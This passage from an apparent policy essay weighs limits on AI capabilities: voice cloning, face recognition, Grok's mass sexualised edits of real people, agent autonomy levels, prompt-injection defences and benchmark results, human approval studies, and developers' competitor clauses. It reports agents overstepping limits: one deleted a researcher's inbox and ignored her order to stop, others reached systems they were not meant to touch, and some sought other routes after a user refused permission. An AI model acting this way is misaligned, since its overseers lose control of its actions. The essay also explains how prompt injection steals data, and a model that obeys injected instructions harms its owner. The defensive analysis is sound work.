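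The loss of public knowledge is easier to see. Seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, VulnCheck was still trying to determine from Anthropic's ledger whether the company had exaggerated. Anthropic did publish a 244-page account of the model, and the UK AI Security Institute tested it. Such testing helps, but the essay argues that access for a few partners probably doesn't provide most of the benefits of public release, because many more people try many more things with a public model.

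This objection is strongest against a company that keeps using a powerful model internally while the public gets nothing, as with Model 2 and the first months of Mythos Preview. It is much weaker against the Astra release, because OpenAI slowed some training as well as the release, and the public soon got a model with most of its abilities. If a skill stays restricted, a developer can still publish how well the model performs at it and let independent testers confirm the results, so that people without access at least know what they need to defend against.

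## Voices, faces and images of real people

Writing an exploit or altering a virus takes some skill even with a model's help, but anyone can upload a photograph or a short recording. This makes features that copy voices, recognise faces or edit pictures of people easy to misuse. The harmful option is usually easy to name, such as "speak in this person's voice", and most of the product works without it. It often harms people who never used the product.

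### Copying a voice

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from 15 seconds of recorded speech. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT's preset voices, which were based on recordings by professional actors, but let only a few partners use it to copy other people's voices. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) says that OpenAI was especially mindful of the risks because it was an election year. It also urges banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

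Most users lost very little, because they could still have text read aloud in a natural voice, but people who needed one particular voice lost more. One partner, the health system Lifespan, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for school. Another partner translated people's videos into other languages in their own voices.

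OpenAI has gradually relaxed this limit. GPT-4o, released in 2024, could produce speech without a separate voice model, but OpenAI announced in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) that the model would use only preset voices. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) reported broader access to custom voices, though only for eligible customers. By October 2026, OpenAI let approved customers copy a voice from a sample of up to a minute if the same speaker also recorded a fixed sentence of consent. Any developer could create a voice from a written description but could not ask for an imitation of a named person.

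The consent sentence is a good check for most purposes, but it excludes the people with the strongest claim to the feature, those who can no longer speak and so can't read it aloud. The patient at Lifespan would presumably have needed an exception. A fraudster could fake the sentence with another cloning tool, but would then have little need for OpenAI's.

Microsoft has made three different decisions about similar technology. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) described a model whose speech matched or beat real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and likeness to the speaker on two standard datasets. They thought it could help people with aphasia or motor neurone disease. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* says the company had no plans to put the model in a product or give the public access, since people could use it to impersonate someone or fool a voice identification system.

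In August 2025, Microsoft published another speech model, VibeVoice, for anyone to download. It removed the code 11 days later because people had used it in ways the company hadn't intended (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*). The weights of one version remained available in 2026, and other people had uploaded copies of the model.

In June 2026 Microsoft launched MAI-Voice-2, which copies voices only for customers who apply for access and upload the speaker's recorded consent. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) says that five seconds of audio can be enough to copy a voice. In Microsoft's listening tests, 45.5% of responses favoured the model's speech and 44% favoured real recordings.

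By then, a free alternative existed. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (January 2026) presents models that copy a voice from three seconds of audio. They matched the speaker's voice more closely than two commercial services did in all ten languages tested, and their licence lets anyone download, change and sell them. Many paid services also did little to prevent misuse. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six lacked basic steps to stop people from copying a voice without permission.

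Developers can release an open-weight speech model without the ability to copy voices, as the French company Mistral did with Voxtral in March 2026. Voxtral needs a component called an encoder to turn a recording into numbers that the rest of the model can imitate, and Mistral published the model without it. vLLM's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model, warns that trying to copy a voice produces an error, while the preset voices work normally. A missing encoder is much harder to get around than a filter that users can delete, although a skilled team could try to train a replacement. Mistral also had a commercial reason to withhold the encoder, because it offered custom voices in its proprietary version, according to the *Voxtral TTS Demo*.

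The harm recorded so far is fairly small next to other AI-assisted fraud. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that Americans lost $893 million in 2025 to crimes they linked to AI, of which just over $5 million came from calls that used a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports another $30 million or more from business fraud that used AI-written emails and cloned voices. Together these make up about 4% of the total. The true losses are probably higher, since many victims never report a fraud or never learn that the voice was fake, and investment scams may use cloned voices too.

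### Recognising a face

When OpenAI let GPT-4 interpret images in 2023, it trained the model to refuse requests to identify people in photographs. OpenAI reported that the model did so more than 98% of the time. The danger was that anyone could photograph a stranger on a train or at a protest and learn their name. Privacy laws in Illinois and Europe also restrict the use of facial data without consent.

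Sighted users could still ask about anything else in the picture, so most of them lost little. The loss was larger for users of Be My Eyes, an app that describes blind people's surroundings to them and was one of the first products to use the model. They wanted to know who was in a room and what people looked like, which a sighted person learns at a glance. For a while in 2023 the app obscured faces altogether, so they couldn't even get a description of someone's expression.

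An app can describe a person's face without naming the person, and OpenAI said it hoped to offer such descriptions. A more permissive rule could also let blind users register friends who agree to it. The app would then compare faces only with that short list, so strangers would stay anonymous. As with the consent sentence for voices, the person whose face it is would decide.

Face search websites such as PimEyes already let people look for other photographs of a stranger. But people have to visit these sites separately and often pay to use them, whereas a general assistant with a camera could name everyone in view while its owner was doing something else.

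### Putting someone in a video

OpenAI built consent into its Sora video app from the launch in September 2025. To appear in videos, users recorded themselves once, chose who else could use their likeness, and could withdraw permission later. The app blocked videos of living public figures who hadn't opted in. Users couldn't make joke videos about those politicians and celebrities, but they could still use the rest of the video generator.

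The rule didn't cover the dead. Users soon made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in October OpenAI stopped them from depicting him after his estate complained. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same protection. The actor Bryan Cranston found that his voice and likeness had appeared without his permission. The rules already prohibited this, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. These changes made the limit stricter, while OpenAI loosened its voice limits over time.

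### Grok and the photographs on X

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did the opposite with its chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, people on xAI's social network X could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The surge began on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini.

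Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find women and sexual content in 525,000 images, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined about 20,000 images, as did Bouchaud in *Grok Unleashed*. TechSpot reports a higher figure from the researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Estimate by | Images from | What counted | Share of Grok's images |
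|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | Around the start of January | Sexualised images | 85% |

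The first three figures are closer than they look. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, and 81% of 53% is 43%, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. That 41% amounts to at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center used a broader definition and estimated about 3 million images over 11 days. Some of these images may show people who had agreed or who don't exist, so neither total is an exact count of victims.

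The Center also estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children. It extrapolated this from 101 such images in its sample, so given sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

xAI restricted the feature in steps. At the start of January, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, but Futurism pointed out that paying users could still undress people. About a week later X blocked requests to its Grok account for real people in revealing clothes. Grok then mostly refused bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece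 swimsuits.

The new rule didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could keep making sexual images in private. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, which looks for child abuse material online, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit images of well-known women on Grok.

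Legitimate users would have lost little from a much earlier limit, because they could still have changed backgrounds, restored old photographs and made pictures of imaginary people. A wide safety margin, such as blocking all changes to the clothes of real people, would also have prevented the leotard images. It would have stopped users from trying on a coat in a photograph of themselves too, but that loss is small and a consent check could avoid it.

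The case also shows why a developer shouldn't measure a feature's benefit by how much people use it. During the surge, roughly half of Grok's images were sexual, so by usage this was one of the most successful features X had ever had. X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January, though he didn't mention the images. Users who get the picture they asked for don't complain, so a developer that listens mainly to its customers will learn about this harm late. The objections come from the people pictured, like the woman who wrote under an image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission".

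### Once other tools can do the same

Withholding Grok's option to undress people in photographs would probably have made a difference, even though other programs had long been able to do it. Grok made about 1.5 million more sexualised images of women in the first nine days of the surge than in the nine days before, even if every image it made in the earlier period was of that kind. Most of its users apparently hadn't gone looking for the other programs. Grok was free, needed no skill and posted the result where the victim's friends could see it.

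The drop after 8 January is weaker evidence, because a fad might have faded anyway and some users may have moved to the private app. Withholding the capability also leaves a lot of abuse in place. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes much further than Grok.

A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars with a cloned voice will spend an hour installing a free model. The share of harm that would happen anyway is therefore probably much higher for cloned voices than it was for Grok's pictures. That share also rises as free tools improve, which changes what kind of limit makes sense.

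Suppose a voice-copying feature could cause 10 units of harm and bring 3 units of benefit. Withholding it from nearly everyone prevents 90% of the avoidable harm but loses all the benefit. A consent check prevents 50% of the avoidable harm and loses 0.3 units of benefit. The table shows the net gain from each option.

| Limit | 20% of the harm would happen anyway | 90% would happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
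| Withhold the feature | 4.2 | −2.1 |
| Require the speaker's consent | 3.7 | 0.2 |

With these invented numbers, withholding is slightly better while good alternatives are rare and clearly worse once they are common. The consent check is worthwhile in both cases because it gives up so little. OpenAI took roughly this approach, and a developer in its position has no reason to drop the check just because a free model lacks one. The check still stops casual impersonation and keeps the company from taking part in other impersonation.

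Regulators can also make the alternatives harder to find. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), several countries banned Grok and at least six opened investigations. In September, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks to add measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December. Such a ban applies to the websites a blocked user might turn to next, which no single developer controls, but it will do much less about models people have already downloaded.

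It also depends on enforcement. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has, since the law already required large platforms to deal with such risks. Eleven months after the surge, Vergnolle still treated the European Commission's investigation of Grok as a test of whether that law works.

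## Limits on what agents may do unsupervised

Limits on voices and images restrict what a model produces, but agents also act, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Whoever deploys an agent chooses which tools and data it can reach and how often a person has to approve its actions. Neither choice changes how capable the model is, so a deployer can restrict access and require more approvals while keeping most of the model's usefulness.

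### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats the tools an agent has and how closely it is supervised as independent settings. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with a browser and a code editor may stop for feedback before every important step. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels by the user's remaining role, illustrating them with a request to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

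| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work, and the agent suggests searches or writes summaries on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
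| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

The same model could run at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may run with a given set of tools. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool.

A lower level of autonomy isn't always much safer. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve". If the user always approves, the two are about equally risky.

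### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents with the highest level of autonomy. They define these fully autonomous agents as ones that can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people set in advance.

Their argument starts from the premise that risk grows as people hand over control. They examined how more autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. An agent that takes many steps can build on its own mistakes, and an agent with access to more accounts can leak or damage more. This part of the argument is convincing, but their analysis also finds that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as efficiency and help for people with disabilities. The analysis is based on published research and companies' descriptions of their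 products, so it doesn't show whether the risks or the benefits grow faster.

Mitchell and colleagues then argue that full autonomy is worse than the level just below it. As long as developers decide which functions an agent can call, they can block the dangerous ones. An agent that writes its own code can do things that nobody thought to block, and might override the controls on it. But a sandbox limits what any code can reach, whoever wrote it. Coding agents already write and run code routinely, and most people wouldn't call them out of control. Their argument is stronger for agents that run outside a sandbox or can change its settings.

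Another premise is that people catch errors that machines miss. In 1980, American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. But those people had independent information and a strong reason to look at it, which someone approving an agent's fiftieth command of the afternoon often lacks. Feng and colleagues add that a user's corrections may make the result worse when the information is too complex for the user to follow.

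Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. Supporters reply that full autonomy could help us understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. They also hope that artificial general intelligence, which they say would be fully autonomous, will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such a system should leave people some control. This seems right to me as a default, because an off switch and a few fixed limits take away very little of the benefit.

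The argument against letting an agent work for hours is much weaker when the agent is in a sandbox, where Feng and colleagues think even level 5 may be justified.

### The permission that completes an attack

The last permission an agent receives can add most of the risk, mainly because of prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. No developer has a reliable defence against this yet.

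An attacker can use an injected instruction to steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, much as removing either molecule design or laboratory work broke up the dangerous combination in the earlier example.

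Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. At a minimum, its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check. Property C covers more than sending messages, so the rule also applies to an agent that strangers could trick into deleting its owner's files.

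Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. A developer can remove A by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment with no real mail, or control C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Controlling C is clearly the best option for most people, because they need help with mail from strangers and an assistant without access to their inbox would be useless.

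Some invented figures show how little this might cost. Suppose reading and drafting save the owner 40 minutes a day, and sending without review saves another two. Over 240 working days at $30 an hour, that is $4,800 for reading and drafting and $240 for sending. Suppose also a 1% chance each year that a malicious email takes control of the assistant. If the assistant can't send anything, the worst result is a misleading summary or a strange draft, costing perhaps $50. If it can, it may forward the whole inbox to a thief, costing perhaps $50,000.

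| What the assistant may do | Yearly benefit | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read and draft | $4,800 | $0.50 |
| Read, draft and send | $5,040 | $500 |

Permission to send accounts for about 5% of the total benefit and 99.9% of the harm, so the owner should withhold it. Sending would be worth allowing if the chance of a takeover were below about 0.5% a year. The owner could also recover some of the two minutes by letting the assistant send freely to a few colleagues and checking everything else.

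The limit has to cover every way the assistant could send data out. An assistant that can't send email but can open any web address it writes could put private data in the address, so Meta suggests restricting such requests too. The owner also has to read the drafts, including the recipients' names.

The rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, since an agent that never reads a stranger's message can still delete the wrong folder. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and ignored her when she told it to stop. An agent can ignore a written instruction, but it couldn't have deleted her mail if its account had lacked permission to delete. In several tests in 2026, agents also accessed external systems that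 their testers never meant them to touch, so the software around an agent has to enforce the important limits.

### How much work the limits prevent

CaMeL, a design from 2025, is one of the strictest defences against prompt injection. It splits the agent into two models. The first receives only the owner's request and writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads any emails or web pages. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A malicious email with an instruction to forward the inbox may mislead the second model, but the program has no step for forwarding anything. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from and can block it from reaching the wrong recipient.

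The drawback is that the planning model has to prepare for everything in advance. If the owner asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the planning model can't know which tools the tasks will require.

Researchers often measure the loss in capability with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on it and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but also the most costly for four of the five models tested. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL let none of 629 attacks through but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. A looser design completed 59 of those tasks but let a few attacks through.

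Other limits vary a lot in how much capability they give up. *NOMOS* (2026) compares choosing a set of tools before each task with checking every action against a written policy. *SPA* (2026) tests a rule that stops untrusted data from reaching sensitive tools, added to an agent that already plans in advance.

| Limit | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ma and colleagues) | 70% → 40% | 0.3% → almost none |
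| Tools chosen for each task (*NOMOS*) | 79% → 58% | 46.5% → 11.8% |
| Every action checked (*NOMOS*) | 79% → 71% | 46.5% → none |
| Untrusted data blocked (*SPA*) | 53% → 29% | 0.4% → none |

The last row shows how much capability an agent can lose for a small final gain in security. The rule stopped four attacks out of 949, but the agent could no longer complete almost half of the tasks it could before. That loss might be acceptable when an agent manages a company's bank accounts, but not when it books restaurants.

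The loss in performance also depends on the test. Choosing tools in advance lowered performance by 21 percentage points in *NOMOS*, which used only 16 harmless tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for the same kind of limit on 76 tasks with an older model, GPT-4o, and found no loss, with 6.5% of attacks succeeding. The loss from limiting tools can range from almost nothing to a large drop, depending on whether the chosen tools include everything the task needs.

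Strict designs seem to hurt the performance of stronger models less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On a set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo, it cut the rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, and no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL.

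That doesn't make GPT-5.5 safe without a defence. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its tests partly because leading models already resist the benchmark's standard attacks. But real attackers adapt, and Ma and colleagues found that a filter that stopped every standard attack on a small model let through 28% of adapted ones. So AgentDojo may now understate how much protection a strict limit gives, even where it fairly measures the work lost to that limit.

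The performance loss is larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do if a cookie banner appeared, a page failed to load or a button had moved. The plans were about four times as long as those for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. An attacker could still mislead the model that reads the screen and make the agent follow the wrong branch of its plan.

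### Why people approve without reading

Asking a person to approve each action seems to avoid this loss, because the agent can still do anything the person allows, but it takes time. *SPIDES* (2026) compares two defences for browser agents, one that needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task and a less thorough one that needed 0.22. If each approval takes 20 seconds, a person who gives an agent 50 tasks a day spends about 31 minutes on approvals with the first defence and 4 minutes with the second. The comparison assumes a user who can always tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

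Users often fail to reject dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

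An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People caught only six that it missed, so having both review every command would have raised the rate to 89.6%. The testers knew they were in a test environment, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also defending a decision to replace manual approval as the default. Even so, people would have to do several times better in real work than in the test to match the automatic check.

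Many users stop reviewing what agents do. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The agent had blanket approval in 80 of these cases, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

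Yan tested whether it is better to let users set rules once than to ask them each time. In the study, 113 people who were not programmers supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and others set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

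The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once setup was included. They also blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than one-by-one approval did, by 20 percentage points. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had personally approved 133.

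A sandbox reduces permission requests more effectively, because the agent can act freely where it can't do much damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut these requests in Claude Code by 84%. But someone has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

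People pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is bad rather than dangerous, but the difference shows that they read the plans. It also fits Anthropic's finding, in another analysis of coding sessions, that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

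### What agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

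The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% may rise. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it, and agents that work in medicine or finance will probably take irreversible actions more often. Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 actions.

People supervised agents less on harder tasks, and were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

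Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the approval experiments support it. Watching lets a user interrupt a long coding task halfway through, but it doesn't help once a payment has gone out.

Current products give users rather crude controls. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either asked for approval very often or relied on an automatic reviewer that users could hardly inspect or adjust. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, every action covered by a permission needed approval, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions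 for the browser, so users depended on whatever limits OpenAI had built in.

Companies have been more cautious about letting agents spend money. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies had held off releasing agents that could buy things on their own, since an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. Meta likewise suggests that a travel assistant should ask before booking or paying a deposit. A spending limit is even simpler and doesn't depend on anyone's attention, because an agent with a prepaid $50 card can't lose more than $50.

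### Which actions to reserve for people

Human approval is most useful when an action can't be undone, sends something outside the organisation, or puts a lot of money or an important system at risk. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, of which eight are irreversible and another 32 are external or high-value. Reviewing all 1,000 for 10 seconds each would take almost three hours, but reviewing only those 40 for a minute each would take 40 minutes.

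This works only if the software can identify which actions belong on the list, and the name of a tool may not be enough. For example, sharing a folder exposes salary data if the agent has already moved the payroll into it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. A useful request for approval would therefore show what will change, who will receive what, and where the data came from. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the user can reverse the action.

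The same study found that agents often look for another way to do the task after a user refuses permission. This helps if the user objected only to one method, but not if the user objected to the goal. When a user refuses to let an agent publish a report, the refusal should cover every site where the agent could publish it.

For the other 960 actions, a sandbox and an automatic check will usually protect people better than a stream of approval requests. The automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, so if an agent can destroy a production database, the company also needs to back up the database or give the agent an account that can't destroy it. A company that relies on human approval can test it by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did, and counting how many people approve it.

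## When competitors offer the same capability

A company that makes its agent ask before paying a bill protects itself, whatever other companies do. But withholding a model's ability to write exploits is meant to protect everyone else from attackers, who can use any developer's model. The fourth premise, that withholding a capability lowers total harm, therefore depends partly on whether rivals offer it.

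### The case against acting alone

If a rival supplies the same capability, the share of harm that would happen anyway (*a*) gets close to 1. Withholding the capability then prevents almost no harm, but users still lose the benefit. Tom Uren (2026) similarly argued in a security newsletter in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over limiting Anthropic's Mythos moot.

Suppose two developers could each offer exploit writing. Attackers need only one of them, so the second adds very little harm.

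| Who offers exploit writing | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One developer | 8 | 64 | −56 |
| Both | 10 | 65 | −55 |

Once one developer offers the capability, the other adds 2 units of benefit and 1 of harm by offering it too, so the decision rule says it should. If each expects the other to go ahead, they end up at −55 when they could have had 0, and neither can improve the result by withdrawing alone.

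Two developers that cared only about the total would both withhold exploit writing if each were sure the other would, so they would mainly need a way to check. Profit makes this harder. Suppose each developer earns the benefit it provides and counts only a tenth of the harm. If its rival withholds exploit writing, it gains 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 by offering it. If its rival offers it, offering it too improves its result from −6.4 to −1.5. Both therefore offer it and get −1.5 each, although they would each get 0 if both withheld it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Being able to check isn't enough here, and someone has to make offering the capability less profitable.

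### Clauses about competitors

Several companies wrote this reasoning into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | What its framework allowed in October 2025 |
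|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones, while pressing the US government to act |
| OpenAI | Lowering safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but keeping them stronger than the rival's and announcing the change |
| Google DeepMind | Lowering security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
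| Meta | Rating a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without it |
| Microsoft | Comparing a model's help with existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Comparing a model's help with public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it couldn't yet tell whether its own model had passed a threshold, and it would know much less about a competitor's. Rivals may also keep some of their safeguards secret.

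Even with perfect information, total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the model with weaker safeguards, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely. A would-be terrorist may try the best-known assistant, so a famous company that drops a safeguard can add risk even if an obscure model already lacks it.

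The reasoning is weakest for accidents. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives dangerous health advice to 100 of every million users. A company that copies the rival's weak safeguards will harm another 100 people for every million of its own users. Those people weren't using the rival's chatbot, so the rival's carelessness doesn't excuse the company. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more people.

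The clauses also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's protects only modestly against this. If the rival blocks 20% of attacks, OpenAI could meet that condition by blocking 25%, even if it had blocked 95% before. Its separate condition on total risk might still prevent this, but it is the hardest one to check.

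Williams and colleagues recommend that nobody accept these clauses as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion, but they don't propose replacement rules. They also warn companies that weakening a safeguard may increase their legal liability, because a company that once guarded against a harm can hardly call it unforeseeable. Meta has since moved away from this approach by leaving other general-purpose AI out of the baseline in its 2026 framework.

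### A promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its clause and dropped a larger commitment. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now says it can't promise to pause without considering what other developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

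Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards. For example, researchers at RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

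Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one able to automate AI research) in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to continue is greatest, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

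In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety promises. This distrust could make cooperation harder, because a developer that would restrain itself if its competitors did the same needs to believe their promises.

Anthropic's argument supports continuing to develop a model much better than it supports releasing every skill the model has. A developer that stops training may fall behind at everything, while one that blocks exploit writing loses some security customers but keeps the programmers, scientists and office workers who use its model, and can continue its safety research. Anthropic accepted this smaller loss when it released Fable 5 with strict filters, four months after dropping the promise to pause.

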